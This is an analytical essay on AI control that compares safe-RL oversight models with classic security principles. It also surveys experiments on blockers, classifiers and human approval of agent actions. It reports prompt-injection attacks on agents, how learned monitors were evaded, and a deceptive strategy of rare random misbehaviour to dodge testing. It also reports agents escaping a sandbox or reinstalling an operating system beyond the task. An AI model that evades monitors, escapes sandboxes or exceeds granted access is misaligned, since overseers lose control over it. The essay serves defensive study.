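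The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent can then follow its best guess in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Its shortfall and its rate of asking both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in worlds where some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same state twice.

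The rate of questions may fall very slowly, though. In the 2024 result, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, about 720,000 when n is 10, and a question at almost every step when n is 1,000. An agent might ask fewer questions than the bound allows, and a good internal representation might need fewer dimensions than the raw text. Still, it is hard to see how a company could use the bound to justify running a coding agent unsupervised.

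### Which of these theorems are about control

A good part of this literature concerns alignment rather than control. In a constrained MDP, the limit is part of what the agent optimises, so it restrains only an agent whose training worked. In the mentor models, the agent decides when to ask for help, so a scheming agent could choose not to ask. Safe interruptibility involves both alignment and control, since the button is a control measure while the theorem is about an agent that doesn't learn to resist it.

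The mentor models assume that harm comes from ignorance. Their agents avoid traps once they recognise them, because traps reduce reward and the reward is assumed to be correct. Orseau and Armstrong also assume a correct reward. Shielding doesn't need this assumption, since the shield stops an unsafe action whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

People who propose a human reviewer or a blocker usually assume that the overseer can recognise a dangerous action. Cohen and Hutter think this is risky, because a mentor who might be trusted not to stumble into a complicated disaster might still not notice when an agent's actions are leading to one. In their model, and in Kosoy's and Plaut's, the mentor therefore only has to act safely and never has to judge the agent's plans. But the mentor does have to be able to do the job, so a company that uses agents for work its engineers can't do has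 no such mentor. Shielding uses a specification instead of a human to judge actions, and its planning catches dangerous sequences as long as the abstraction covers them.

The models also assume that the agent doesn't choose its actions in order to mislead the overseer. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but the agent faithfully runs the algorithm. In the shielding model, too, the opponent is the environment. A shield would withstand a deceptive agent as long as the shield gets accurate information about the state of the world, but the model doesn't cover an agent that can edit the logs from which the shield reads that state, unless the developers included the logs in the model.

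Safe RL is still relevant to control. It contributed the idea of stopping an action before it takes effect, which matters a lot when the harm is permanent. Security teams know that requiring a second signature is burdensome, but these theorems show how the number of questions put to the overseer grows with the length of the job and the variety of situations. Safe RL researchers also noticed that blocking an agent's actions during training changes what the agent learns, whereas the defenses around a database did not shape the person attacking it.

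### Permissions, third parties and planning

An MDP starts with a list of available actions. If the coding agent can delete the customer orders, that action is on the list. The safe RL researcher asks when the agent will take it, whereas a security specialist would ask why it is available at all. Shielding comes closest to the security approach because a shield removes actions, but the shield is outside the environment, where the agent can't tamper with it.

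*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends Orseau and Armstrong's idea to several agents, describes installing a kill switch as "no technical challenge". That's fair for a robot that can be unplugged, but it seems much less fair for a program that can copy files, start other programs and change settings on the machine where the switch runs. Orseau and Armstrong don't want just anybody to be able to stop the agent, and they mention a digitally signed message as a way to trigger an interruption. But they leave it to others to decide who holds the key.

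Third parties hardly appear in these models either. An observation in an MDP gives the agent information about the state of the world and isn't treated as an instruction from a stranger with their own aims. But an agent that reads web pages and email is exposed to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions redirect it. Training the agent to ask its mentor about unfamiliar situations isn't a reliable defense, because a competent attacker will make the hidden text look familiar. The models also leave out people whom the agent might harm, except where the designers include them in the cost function.

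Safe RL did consider evasion to some extent. Orseau and Armstrong wrote their paper because an agent might learn to disable the button that interrupts it. But their agent learns this from rewards, over many interruptions, whereas an agent that can read its own instructions and reason about them might work out a way around a check it has never encountered. This difference makes it possible to test the claim that AI control descends from safe RL.

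### What safe RL predicts about deployed agents

Someone who knew only these models, and took their assumptions seriously, should expect roughly the following.

1. In more than half of the incidents in which an agent does serious harm, the agent will have lacked or misread a fact that made its action dangerous. It might have mistaken the live database for a test copy, for instance. An incident counts against this prediction if the agent's records show that it had identified the danger, or the rule against the action, and went ahead anyway.

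2. When a check stops an agent, the agent will usually give up, ask, or repeat the attempt. It will work around the check only if earlier training cost it reward when a check of that kind stopped it. Training records are rarely public, so the clearest evidence against this would be an agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of barrier and gets past it within the same task.

3. In more than half of the incidents, a competent reviewer who saw only the proposed action and the current state, just before the action took effect, would have refused it. Harm that an agent assembled from steps that each looked innocent counts against this, and so does harm from an action whose real effect the agent had hidden.

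## The formal models of computer security

The classic texts of computer security are mostly about how to limit the actions a program can take, and how to keep those limits in place. They date from a time when computers were so expensive that people who didn't trust each other had to share one.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified information on the same machine, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a specialist panel's plan for doing this. Until then the main worry had been outsiders, so the usual defence was a barrier around the computer, and everyone inside it had clearance for everything. But the panel had to plan for a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs.

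That description also fits a coding agent that has turned against its operators. The panel complained that the designers of commercial systems had expected only accidental violations, so their controls could contain mistakes but wouldn't stop deliberate attacks.

The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. The list can take the form of a matrix A, with a row for each subject s (a user or program) and a column for each object o (such as a file). In symbols, the monitor lets s perform an operation x on o only if

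x ∈ A[s, o]

The subject's reasons don't appear in this formula, so the limit holds whatever the subject intends. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the three requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The check therefore didn't run on every access. Treating the whole operating system as the checker would not meet the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into GCOS III several times, so it failed the requirement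 that the checker be tamper-proof.

By the same standard, a trained blocker isn't a reference monitor. Even if it checks every action and the agent can't tamper with it, it fails the standard because nobody can test a neural network completely. The shield for the hot-water tank is closer to a reference monitor because a program derives it from explicit rules.

The panel also worried that someone writing the checker might leave a "trap door", a hidden way to switch the checks off, so it wanted only cleared staff to write that code. A company that took this seriously wouldn't let its coding agents work on the software that restricts them.

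### Least privilege and complete mediation

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected eight design principles. It presented them as warnings rather than absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

Least privilege is one of the eight design principles in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." The paper recommends it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is worth following even if there is no enemy. It also makes investigations easier. If only one program can delete customer orders and the orders disappear, the company knows which program to check.

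*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder include accesses during startup, recovery from a failure, shutdown and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Designers should be cautious about letting it reuse old decisions. If the company withdraws an agent's access to a database at noon, a program that relies on an approval stored that morning will still let the agent in.

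Anthropic has had trouble with start-up in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from 2026, describes several flaws. The agent asks the user whether to trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to load some of the folder's settings before asking. A hostile folder's settings could therefore take effect before the user had agreed to trust it.

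Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *fail-safe defaults*, is that access decisions should rest on permission, so that anything the designers forgot stays off limits. Somebody who can't do their work because a permission is missing will complain, but nobody may notice a missing ban. A blocker tries to recognise what it should refuse and lets everything else through, so its false negatives may also go unnoticed.

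The principle of *least common mechanism* is to minimise what users share, because anything they share could carry information between them. The principle applies to agents too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes (restricted areas for running programs) have influenced each other through a shared service.

### The confused deputy

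Least privilege is harder to apply when one program works for several people. Hardy illustrated this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics for the company in a system directory, so it had permission to write there.

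The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

The compiler is the deputy in the title. It used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request, and it couldn't specify to the operating system which authority to use. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs are inadequate. The compiler can't reject every file in another directory, because customers have good reasons to name such files. It can't reject every file in the system directory either, because some people have legitimate access to it. It could check for the billing file by name, but there are other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a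 command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and permits its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for the statistics file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't get the compiler to write to it.

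An agent that reads email is a deputy too. It acts with its user's authority, and it may read a stranger's message that contains a prompt injection. Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. The compiler's programmers could specify which capability went with which output, but a model deceived by the injection may use the user's capability to carry out the stranger's request.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to another person's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there, and it now also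 checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a similar mistake with an agent for gym reservations. The agent's limits covered which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

### Why designers assume the worst

Kerckhoffs's principle, which Shlegeris borrowed for AI control, comes from two articles on military cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. The wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "The enemy knows the system."

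Saltzer and Schroeder made this one of their eight principles, under the name *open design*. If a design doesn't depend on secrecy, many people can review it. Secrecy is also unrealistic for any system that a lot of people use. Coding agents make that reason stronger, because an agent may have read the documentation and source code of the sandbox it runs in. (Anthropic has published the code of the sandbox that Claude Code uses.)

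Designers could instead estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and spend accordingly. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a version of this called the *work factor*, which compares the work needed to beat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone who types a guess every five seconds needs up to about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Even in this simple case, the estimate depends on who is attacking. For many other mechanisms, the work factor can't be calculated, because the attacker has to find a mistake in the implementation and nobody knows how long that will take.

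Experience with a system doesn't settle the matter either. Ordinary users don't try improper routes, so a flaw can go unnoticed in normal use. Hired attackers may also miss it. If a "tiger team", the red team of the time, failed to break in, Anderson considered the security of the system simply unknown. (None of the teams the panel knew of had failed.)

The difference from a constrained MDP is easy to write down. Let S be the set of things an agent is able to do, p(a) the chance that it does a, and h(a) the harm that results. A constrained MDP limits the average harm, while a security designer tries to limit the worst:

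average harm = Σ p(a)·h(a)

worst harm = max over a ∈ S of h(a)

The second formula does not include the probabilities. This is useful when they are unknown, and almost nothing is known about p(a) for a scheming agent. But without probabilities, the designer can lower the worst harm only by making S smaller or by making the actions in it less harmful, for instance with backups.

### One access token, broad and narrow

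Suppose the company wants its coding agent to find out why the order-history page is slow and fix it. The agent needs an *access token*, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. An engineer in a hurry gives it her own. The table lists what the agent can reach with her token, then what it could reach with a token made for this job.

| | Engineer's token | Token for this job |
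|---|---|---|
| Website code | read, change, publish | read, propose changes |
| Code of other products | read, change, publish | none |
| Live order database | read, change, delete | none |
| Test database with invented orders | read, change, delete | read, change |
| Backups | read, delete | none |
| Payment provider's password | read | none |
| Access tokens | create | none |

Permission to change permissions is easy to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To find out, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the file's permissions, whether he may change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent that can create access tokens could make itself a second one that still works after an engineer cancels the first.

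With the narrow token, the agent can't directly delete the orders or the backups, whether by mistake, on a stranger's instructions or on purpose. The token should also expire when the job ends. (It doesn't govern the agent's internet connection, which the company has to restrict separately.)

The agent can still propose code, though. If an engineer approves a change that contains a harmful line, the website will run that line with its own authority, which includes access to the live database. The website would then be a confused deputy, and the engineer's review might be the only safeguard. So a list of the agent's direct permissions understates what it can cause. Narrowing the token still helps a lot, because the engineer now has one place to check instead of seven.

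### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, applies these ideas to AI agents. It recommends treating the model inside an agent as untrusted, just as an operating system treats each program it runs. A reference monitor outside the model would allow or deny every file access, command, network connection and change to stored data.

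The paper neither assumes nor rules out that the model is misaligned, and it counts the model among the monitor's possible attackers. This approach is very close to AI control as defined here, although the paper doesn't try to remove deceptive behaviour from models.

The paper argues against relying on the model because attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly got past defences of this kind. Adding a second model as a guard may not help much, because it tends to share the first model's weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools the first model 1% of the time and the guard 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. If half of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the guard, both fail once in 200. The paper therefore favours barriers that work in different ways.

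As evidence, it analyses eleven attacks from 2024 and 2025 on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. According to its summary, all eleven involved information that flowed somewhere it shouldn't have, six involved more privilege than the agent needed, and three involved incomplete mediation. In the Claude Code attack, the agent needed approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but one command that didn't need approval could do so as a side effect.

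The classification is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the paper's discussion of the ChatGPT attack mentions a breach of least privilege that its summary leaves out. The paper also argues after the fact about what could have prevented the eleven attacks, without rebuilding the products and repeating the attacks. All eleven came from outsiders. The lesson probably carries over to a scheming agent, because an agent can't use a permission it lacks, whether the attack starts with an outsider or with the agent itself, but these cases don't test that.

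An exercise at Anthropic also supports the paper. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful task that looked routine, and the agent carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the agent's own user, so a safeguard in the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

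*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that such limits are easy to strengthen. With fixed rules and correct enforcement, removing a permission never brings back an action that an earlier rule excluded. In the notation above, the worst harm over a subset can't exceed the worst harm over the full set. Training doesn't guarantee this, since making one bad action less likely may make another more likely.

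### Access too broad for fixed limits

One objection is that an agent is useful because it can do things nobody planned for. The position paper concedes much of this. An Android app has a narrow purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's purpose is whatever the user types and may change during the task. People also want rules such as "do not share sensitive data", but no formal language can define "sensitive" for every case.

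Companies are giving AI models more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company thinks it makes its developers more productive.

Limits can also tire users. Claude Code at first asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, *psychological acceptability*, addresses this problem by requiring protections to be easy enough that people routinely use them correctly.

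The best reply is to divide the work and grant permissions by task. For the slow web page, one agent could read the performance logs and write a report. A second could read the report and the website's code and propose a change. An ordinary program could publish the change once an engineer approved it, so no agent would need the engineer's token.

Anthropic already does some of this. Each Cowork session gets its own limited token, which the company can cancel without cancelling the user's. Users can share a folder for reading only, or for changes but not deletions. Anthropic also built a sandbox for Claude Code, in which the agent can read files and change those in its workspace but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a well-placed limit can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

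Dividing work between agents doesn't always prevent data leaks. Suppose one agent can read customer data and another can use the internet, but neither can do both. If the first can write to a file that the second reads, together they can publish the data. To prevent this, the system could use *information flow control*, which labels each piece of data with its source and gives anything computed from several pieces all of their labels.

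Any part of a language model's output can depend on anything the model has read. Once it has read a confidential record and a web page, the system has to label all its output as both confidential and untrusted. Before long all the data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open problem.

Somebody also has to choose the permissions for each task. If a model chooses them, the monitor will enforce that model's mistakes. The paper calls for formal checks on such choices, but admits that no automatic procedure can guarantee that precise rules match an ambiguous request. Saltzer and Schroeder already called changing permissions a severe complication in 1975, when the requests came from ordinary programs.

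The reply works well for recurring jobs, because engineers can write the permissions once and reuse them, but much less well for an agent investigating why the whole website is down, because nobody can predict what it will need to look at or change.

### What the security models overlook

An access matrix can permit an operation but can't separate good uses of it from bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a misbehaving Cowork agent could still damage everything in the folder the user shared with it. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can issue them to the wrong people. Catching such misuse requires a person or a program to judge the content of each action, as the human overseer and the blocker do in safe RL.

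The formal models also take the untrusted program as given, so they leave out something safe RL researchers noticed, which is that limits during training change what an agent learns. If getting around the sandbox earns reward, the company will have trained its agent to look for gaps. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, though it doesn't trace this to their training. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. An access matrix doesn't show which of those routes an agent is likely to try, so it is little help in deciding which gap to close first.

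### What computer security predicts about deployed agents

Worst-case reasoning isn't a way to predict how often agents will misbehave, but someone who knew only the classic texts should still have some expectations about how the harm will happen when they do.

1. In more than half of the incidents in which an agent does serious harm, it will have used a permission that its task didn't require. An accident counts here as much as an attack. An incident counts against this prediction if the agent needed every permission it used to do harm.

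2. When an agent gets past a technical limit, it will usually take a route that the limit didn't cover, such as a shared service, an approved address or another program's authority. Cases in which the agent defeated a check that did examine the harmful action, for instance by fooling a reviewer who saw it, count against this.

3. When somebody had forbidden the harmful action beforehand, the ban will usually have existed only in the agent's instructions or training, with nothing outside the model to enforce it. The evidence against this would be a record in which at least half of such incidents involved an enforced ban that the agent broke or got around.

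## Experiments with learned blockers and human reviewers

Blockers and human reviewers are useful only if they recognise dangerous actions. Most theorems in safe RL either assume this ability or don't require it. Several experiments have measured it, first in Atari games and more recently with coding agents.

### The Atari experiment

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without causing a single catastrophe along the way. Nobody minds if an Atari character dies, so they had to declare some outcomes catastrophic:

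- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote that chases it.

A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up. The researchers chose them for that reason, so the overseer didn't need any skill at the game.

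Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the game down and checked every frame along with the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network on the record of what they had blocked, setting its threshold low to favor blocking harmless actions over missing dangerous ones. This blocker then permanently replaced the human overseers, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

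Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, which still missed the goal of zero deaths.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents that weren't involved in its training. One had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker stopped it every time. This was the closest the experiment came to testing an agent that tries to do harm. The result is encouraging, but "the paddle is too low" is a very simple rule, and an agent can't get around a blocker that has learned it properly.

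Zero catastrophes is also limited evidence of the blocker's reliability. Once the Pong agent had learned the game, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so ten million frames would contain about 100 attempts. A blocker that stops all 100 could still have a miss rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Why a penalty wasn't enough

The obvious alternative is to punish the agent for catastrophes and trust it to learn. Saunders and colleagues tried this too. A human first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions, as before, but afterwards the agent only received a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never pay. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm capped all rewards and penalties at the same size, so the comparison there is weaker.)

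The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them. The researchers attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning as they learn new things. Once an agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer has recent experience of being penalised there. Further training gradually erases what it learned, until it goes back and has to learn to avoid the area again.

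To check this explanation, they counted how often the Pong agent attempted catastrophes with the blocker still in place. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness or always took its top-rated action.

| | Some randomness | Always the top-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

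Some of the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions were due to randomness, but most disappeared only when the agent stopped learning. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

For AI control, this is an argument for keeping the safeguard outside the agent. The website company's coding agent might have behaved well for a year, but if the developer keeps training the model, last year's record describes a somewhat different agent. A modern language model may not forget as badly as a small network playing Pong, but a fixed blocker stays the same even if the agent forgets. The work on shielding also concluded, by different reasoning, that the safeguard should be outside the agent.

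### How an agent with no intentions beat a blocker

The researchers had banned dying in Road Runner, but the game rewards an agent for dying at exactly the right moment. The agent then repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second, because the second level takes a long time to master.

The first blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. That part of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the blocker failed there.

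The agent found this corner through random exploration, not by trying to deceive anybody. The blocker missed a death there that earned points, so the agent learned to go back. Suppose a blocker catches 999 of every 1,000 ways to die. While the agent tries them at random, the blocker's miss rate is 0.1%. Once the agent has found the one the blocker misses and been rewarded for it, the miss rate approaches 100%, even though the blocker hasn't changed.

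The researchers reviewed the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and found that they had mislabelled some. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The hole came from ordinary clerical errors and disappeared when somebody fixed them, which can be read optimistically. But the researchers knew to look for it because the game counts every death. A test that ended after 15 million frames would have missed the problem, and a company whose agent quietly copies customer data has no similar count to check.

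This result weakens the contrast between the two ancestries. Security specialists assume that somebody is searching for gaps in a defence, and in this safe RL experiment the search arose without anyone intending it. The remaining difference is how visible the search is. The Road Runner agent's death rate spiked several times before it settled on the corner, so an attentive overseer would have had some warning. An agent that planned ahead might find a gap without giving that warning.

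In 2018 Saunders and colleagues published a short version of the study at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It is three pages long and covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so somebody who reads only that version will see two clean successes and miss the study's most useful finding.

### What a blocker costs in human time

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a human has to watch:

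C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time, t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker has to learn from. The ratio ρ is the number of observations a person has to go through for each catastrophic one. For Pong,

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was so low because a new agent blunders into catastrophes all the time. Once the agent has learned to avoid them, ρ rises to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent like that, the same blocker would have taken

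0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 111 days.

That is 111 days without sleep, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach a network that a paddle is too low.

So the better an agent already behaves, the more human labor it takes to train a blocker for it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train one on a coding agent's work. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is catastrophic and that an engineer needs ten seconds to judge each action. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. And 120 examples probably wouldn't be enough, because there are many more ways to ruin a company's data than to lower a paddle.

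Compared with watching forever, though, a blocker saves a lot of labour. In Space Invaders it took four hours to label about 40,000 frames. At that rate, supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 500 hours. (The 2018 version gives 125, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

The formula also suggests that researchers could have the agent seek out catastrophes, which lowers ρ, or call the human only when the agent reaches unfamiliar territory. The second option needs a system that can recognise unfamiliar territory, and if that system misses a new kind of danger, nobody is watching. Saunders raised the same difficulty in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), saying that if an agent meets some situations only late in training, either the human watches the whole time or the system has to detect the new situation and bring the human back.

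Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to make the agent itself learn faster. Their agent first learned to predict the effects of its actions and used those predictions to plan, then switched to ordinary trial and error. A human blocked dangerous moves for at most 1,000 steps, and then a trained blocker took over. They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with a fire to avoid and one with water around an island. The agent that planned had 7 catastrophes in the first world and 22 in the second, compared with 54 and 157 for a standard agent with a blocker.

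The island blocker had caught every dangerous move in a separate test set, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times, probably because it reached situations that the test set didn't represent. If that can happen on a tiny island with four possible moves, a coding agent's blocker could also score well on a test set and still miss dangerous actions in use.

### Redwood's injury classifier

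Redwood's project on injuries in fiction was the most ambitious attempt to make a blocker extremely reliable. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and proposed a fourth. A classifier estimated whether anyone was injured in the new sentence, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

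Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled. Then it paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored low, retrained the classifier on those, and repeated the process with better tools for the contractors. The contractors could submit sentences that the language model would hardly ever write. Ziegler and colleagues justified this choice in their machine-learning experiment partly with a security specialist's reason, that powerful misaligned AI systems might deliberately try to get around their filters.

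Without the filter, about 2.4% of the sentences introduced an injury. With it, the rate fell to about 0.003%, and human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as the unfiltered ones. But the classifier reached this rate before it had seen any of the contractors' attacks, mostly because its threshold was so cautious that the system threw away more than half of the sentences it drew. After all the rounds of attack and retraining, the estimated rate was 0.002%. The difference could easily be chance, since each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test.

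The extra training made the classifier harder to attack. A contractor with the best tools needed about 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and about 26 minutes to fool the last. This is real progress, but 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle to somebody who means harm.

Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by labelling random samples would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tools could produce one for about $8. A commenter noted that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a contractor without the tools would also beat random sampling. Still, the gap is so wide that the 0.003% figure is a poor guide to how an adversary would fare.

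The researchers later said that their first public account had been too positive and that they regretted the impression it gave. One of them had since spent about 40 minutes with the tools and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style rather than to detect injuries better. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

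In the same interview he explained why the project had measured both ordinary failures and resistance to attack. The two measurements loosely correspond to two strategies a deceptive AI system could use. It could wait for a clear sign that it is no longer in training, which resembles an attack because the situation is unlike anything in the training data. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that the developers would probably never see it in training. The second strategy is hard to rule out by testing. If a system misbehaves once in a million outputs, a test of 100,000 outputs will find nothing about nine times out of ten.

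These experiments are dated in one sense, because Redwood's classifier was tiny by today's standards and Redwood's researchers thought a bigger one would have learned more from the same examples.

### What later classifiers have added

A bigger model isn't automatically a better blocker. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research group FAR AI, reports that larger models became clearly more resistant to attack if their training had included attacks, but that size made little difference among models trained only on ordinary data.

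Anthropic has since given its coding agent an automated reviewer, which it calls auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer as a language model with a set of written rules. Because it uses written rules, nobody had to go through thousands of hours of harmless commands to collect examples for it. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision.

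Anthropic tested a learned blocker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and the blocker wrongly stopped 0.4% of them. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A stricter first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions in a day would then set off 85 false alarms instead of 4.

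In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the risky operation but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A blocker in Pong never has to judge authorisation, because a low paddle is forbidden whoever asked for it. With a coding agent, the same command can be fine or disastrous depending on what somebody authorised, as in Hardy's story of the compiler.

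Repeated attack and repair seems to have worked somewhat better here than it did for Redwood. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which is a useful gain but still far from zero.

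### How closely people read what they approve

Shlegeris wrote a simple agent to run commands on his computer. The first version showed him each command and waited for him to press Enter, but he removed that step in a later version. He said that an agent which needs your attention every five seconds for some innocuous command is "totally worthless", and that he wanted to do something else and come back ten minutes later.

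Shlegeris described asking an agent to work out how to connect to a certain machine. It connected, then kept going, and eventually decided to reinstall the operating system, after which the machine wouldn't start. Although he has thought a lot about agents that misuse their access, Shlegeris had removed the confirmation step. That step might have prevented the damage, but only if he was still reading the commands by then.

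Researchers who study security warnings have long known about this problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, review studies which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that Android users often neither noticed nor understood the permissions that apps requested. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent's request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. However, people may not know how carefully they read.

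Anthropic's figure for the share of requests that Claude Code users approve had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026. Such a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users review carelessly, because most requests are harmless. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The same users' rejection of 39% of the plans the agent presents is more suggestive, since they evidently do read some things.

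Measuring attention directly requires planting a dangerous request and seeing whether people refuse it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

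Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, so they deserve some caution. The testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at stake, though knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. The testers who got past 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked quickly, which would exaggerate the decline.

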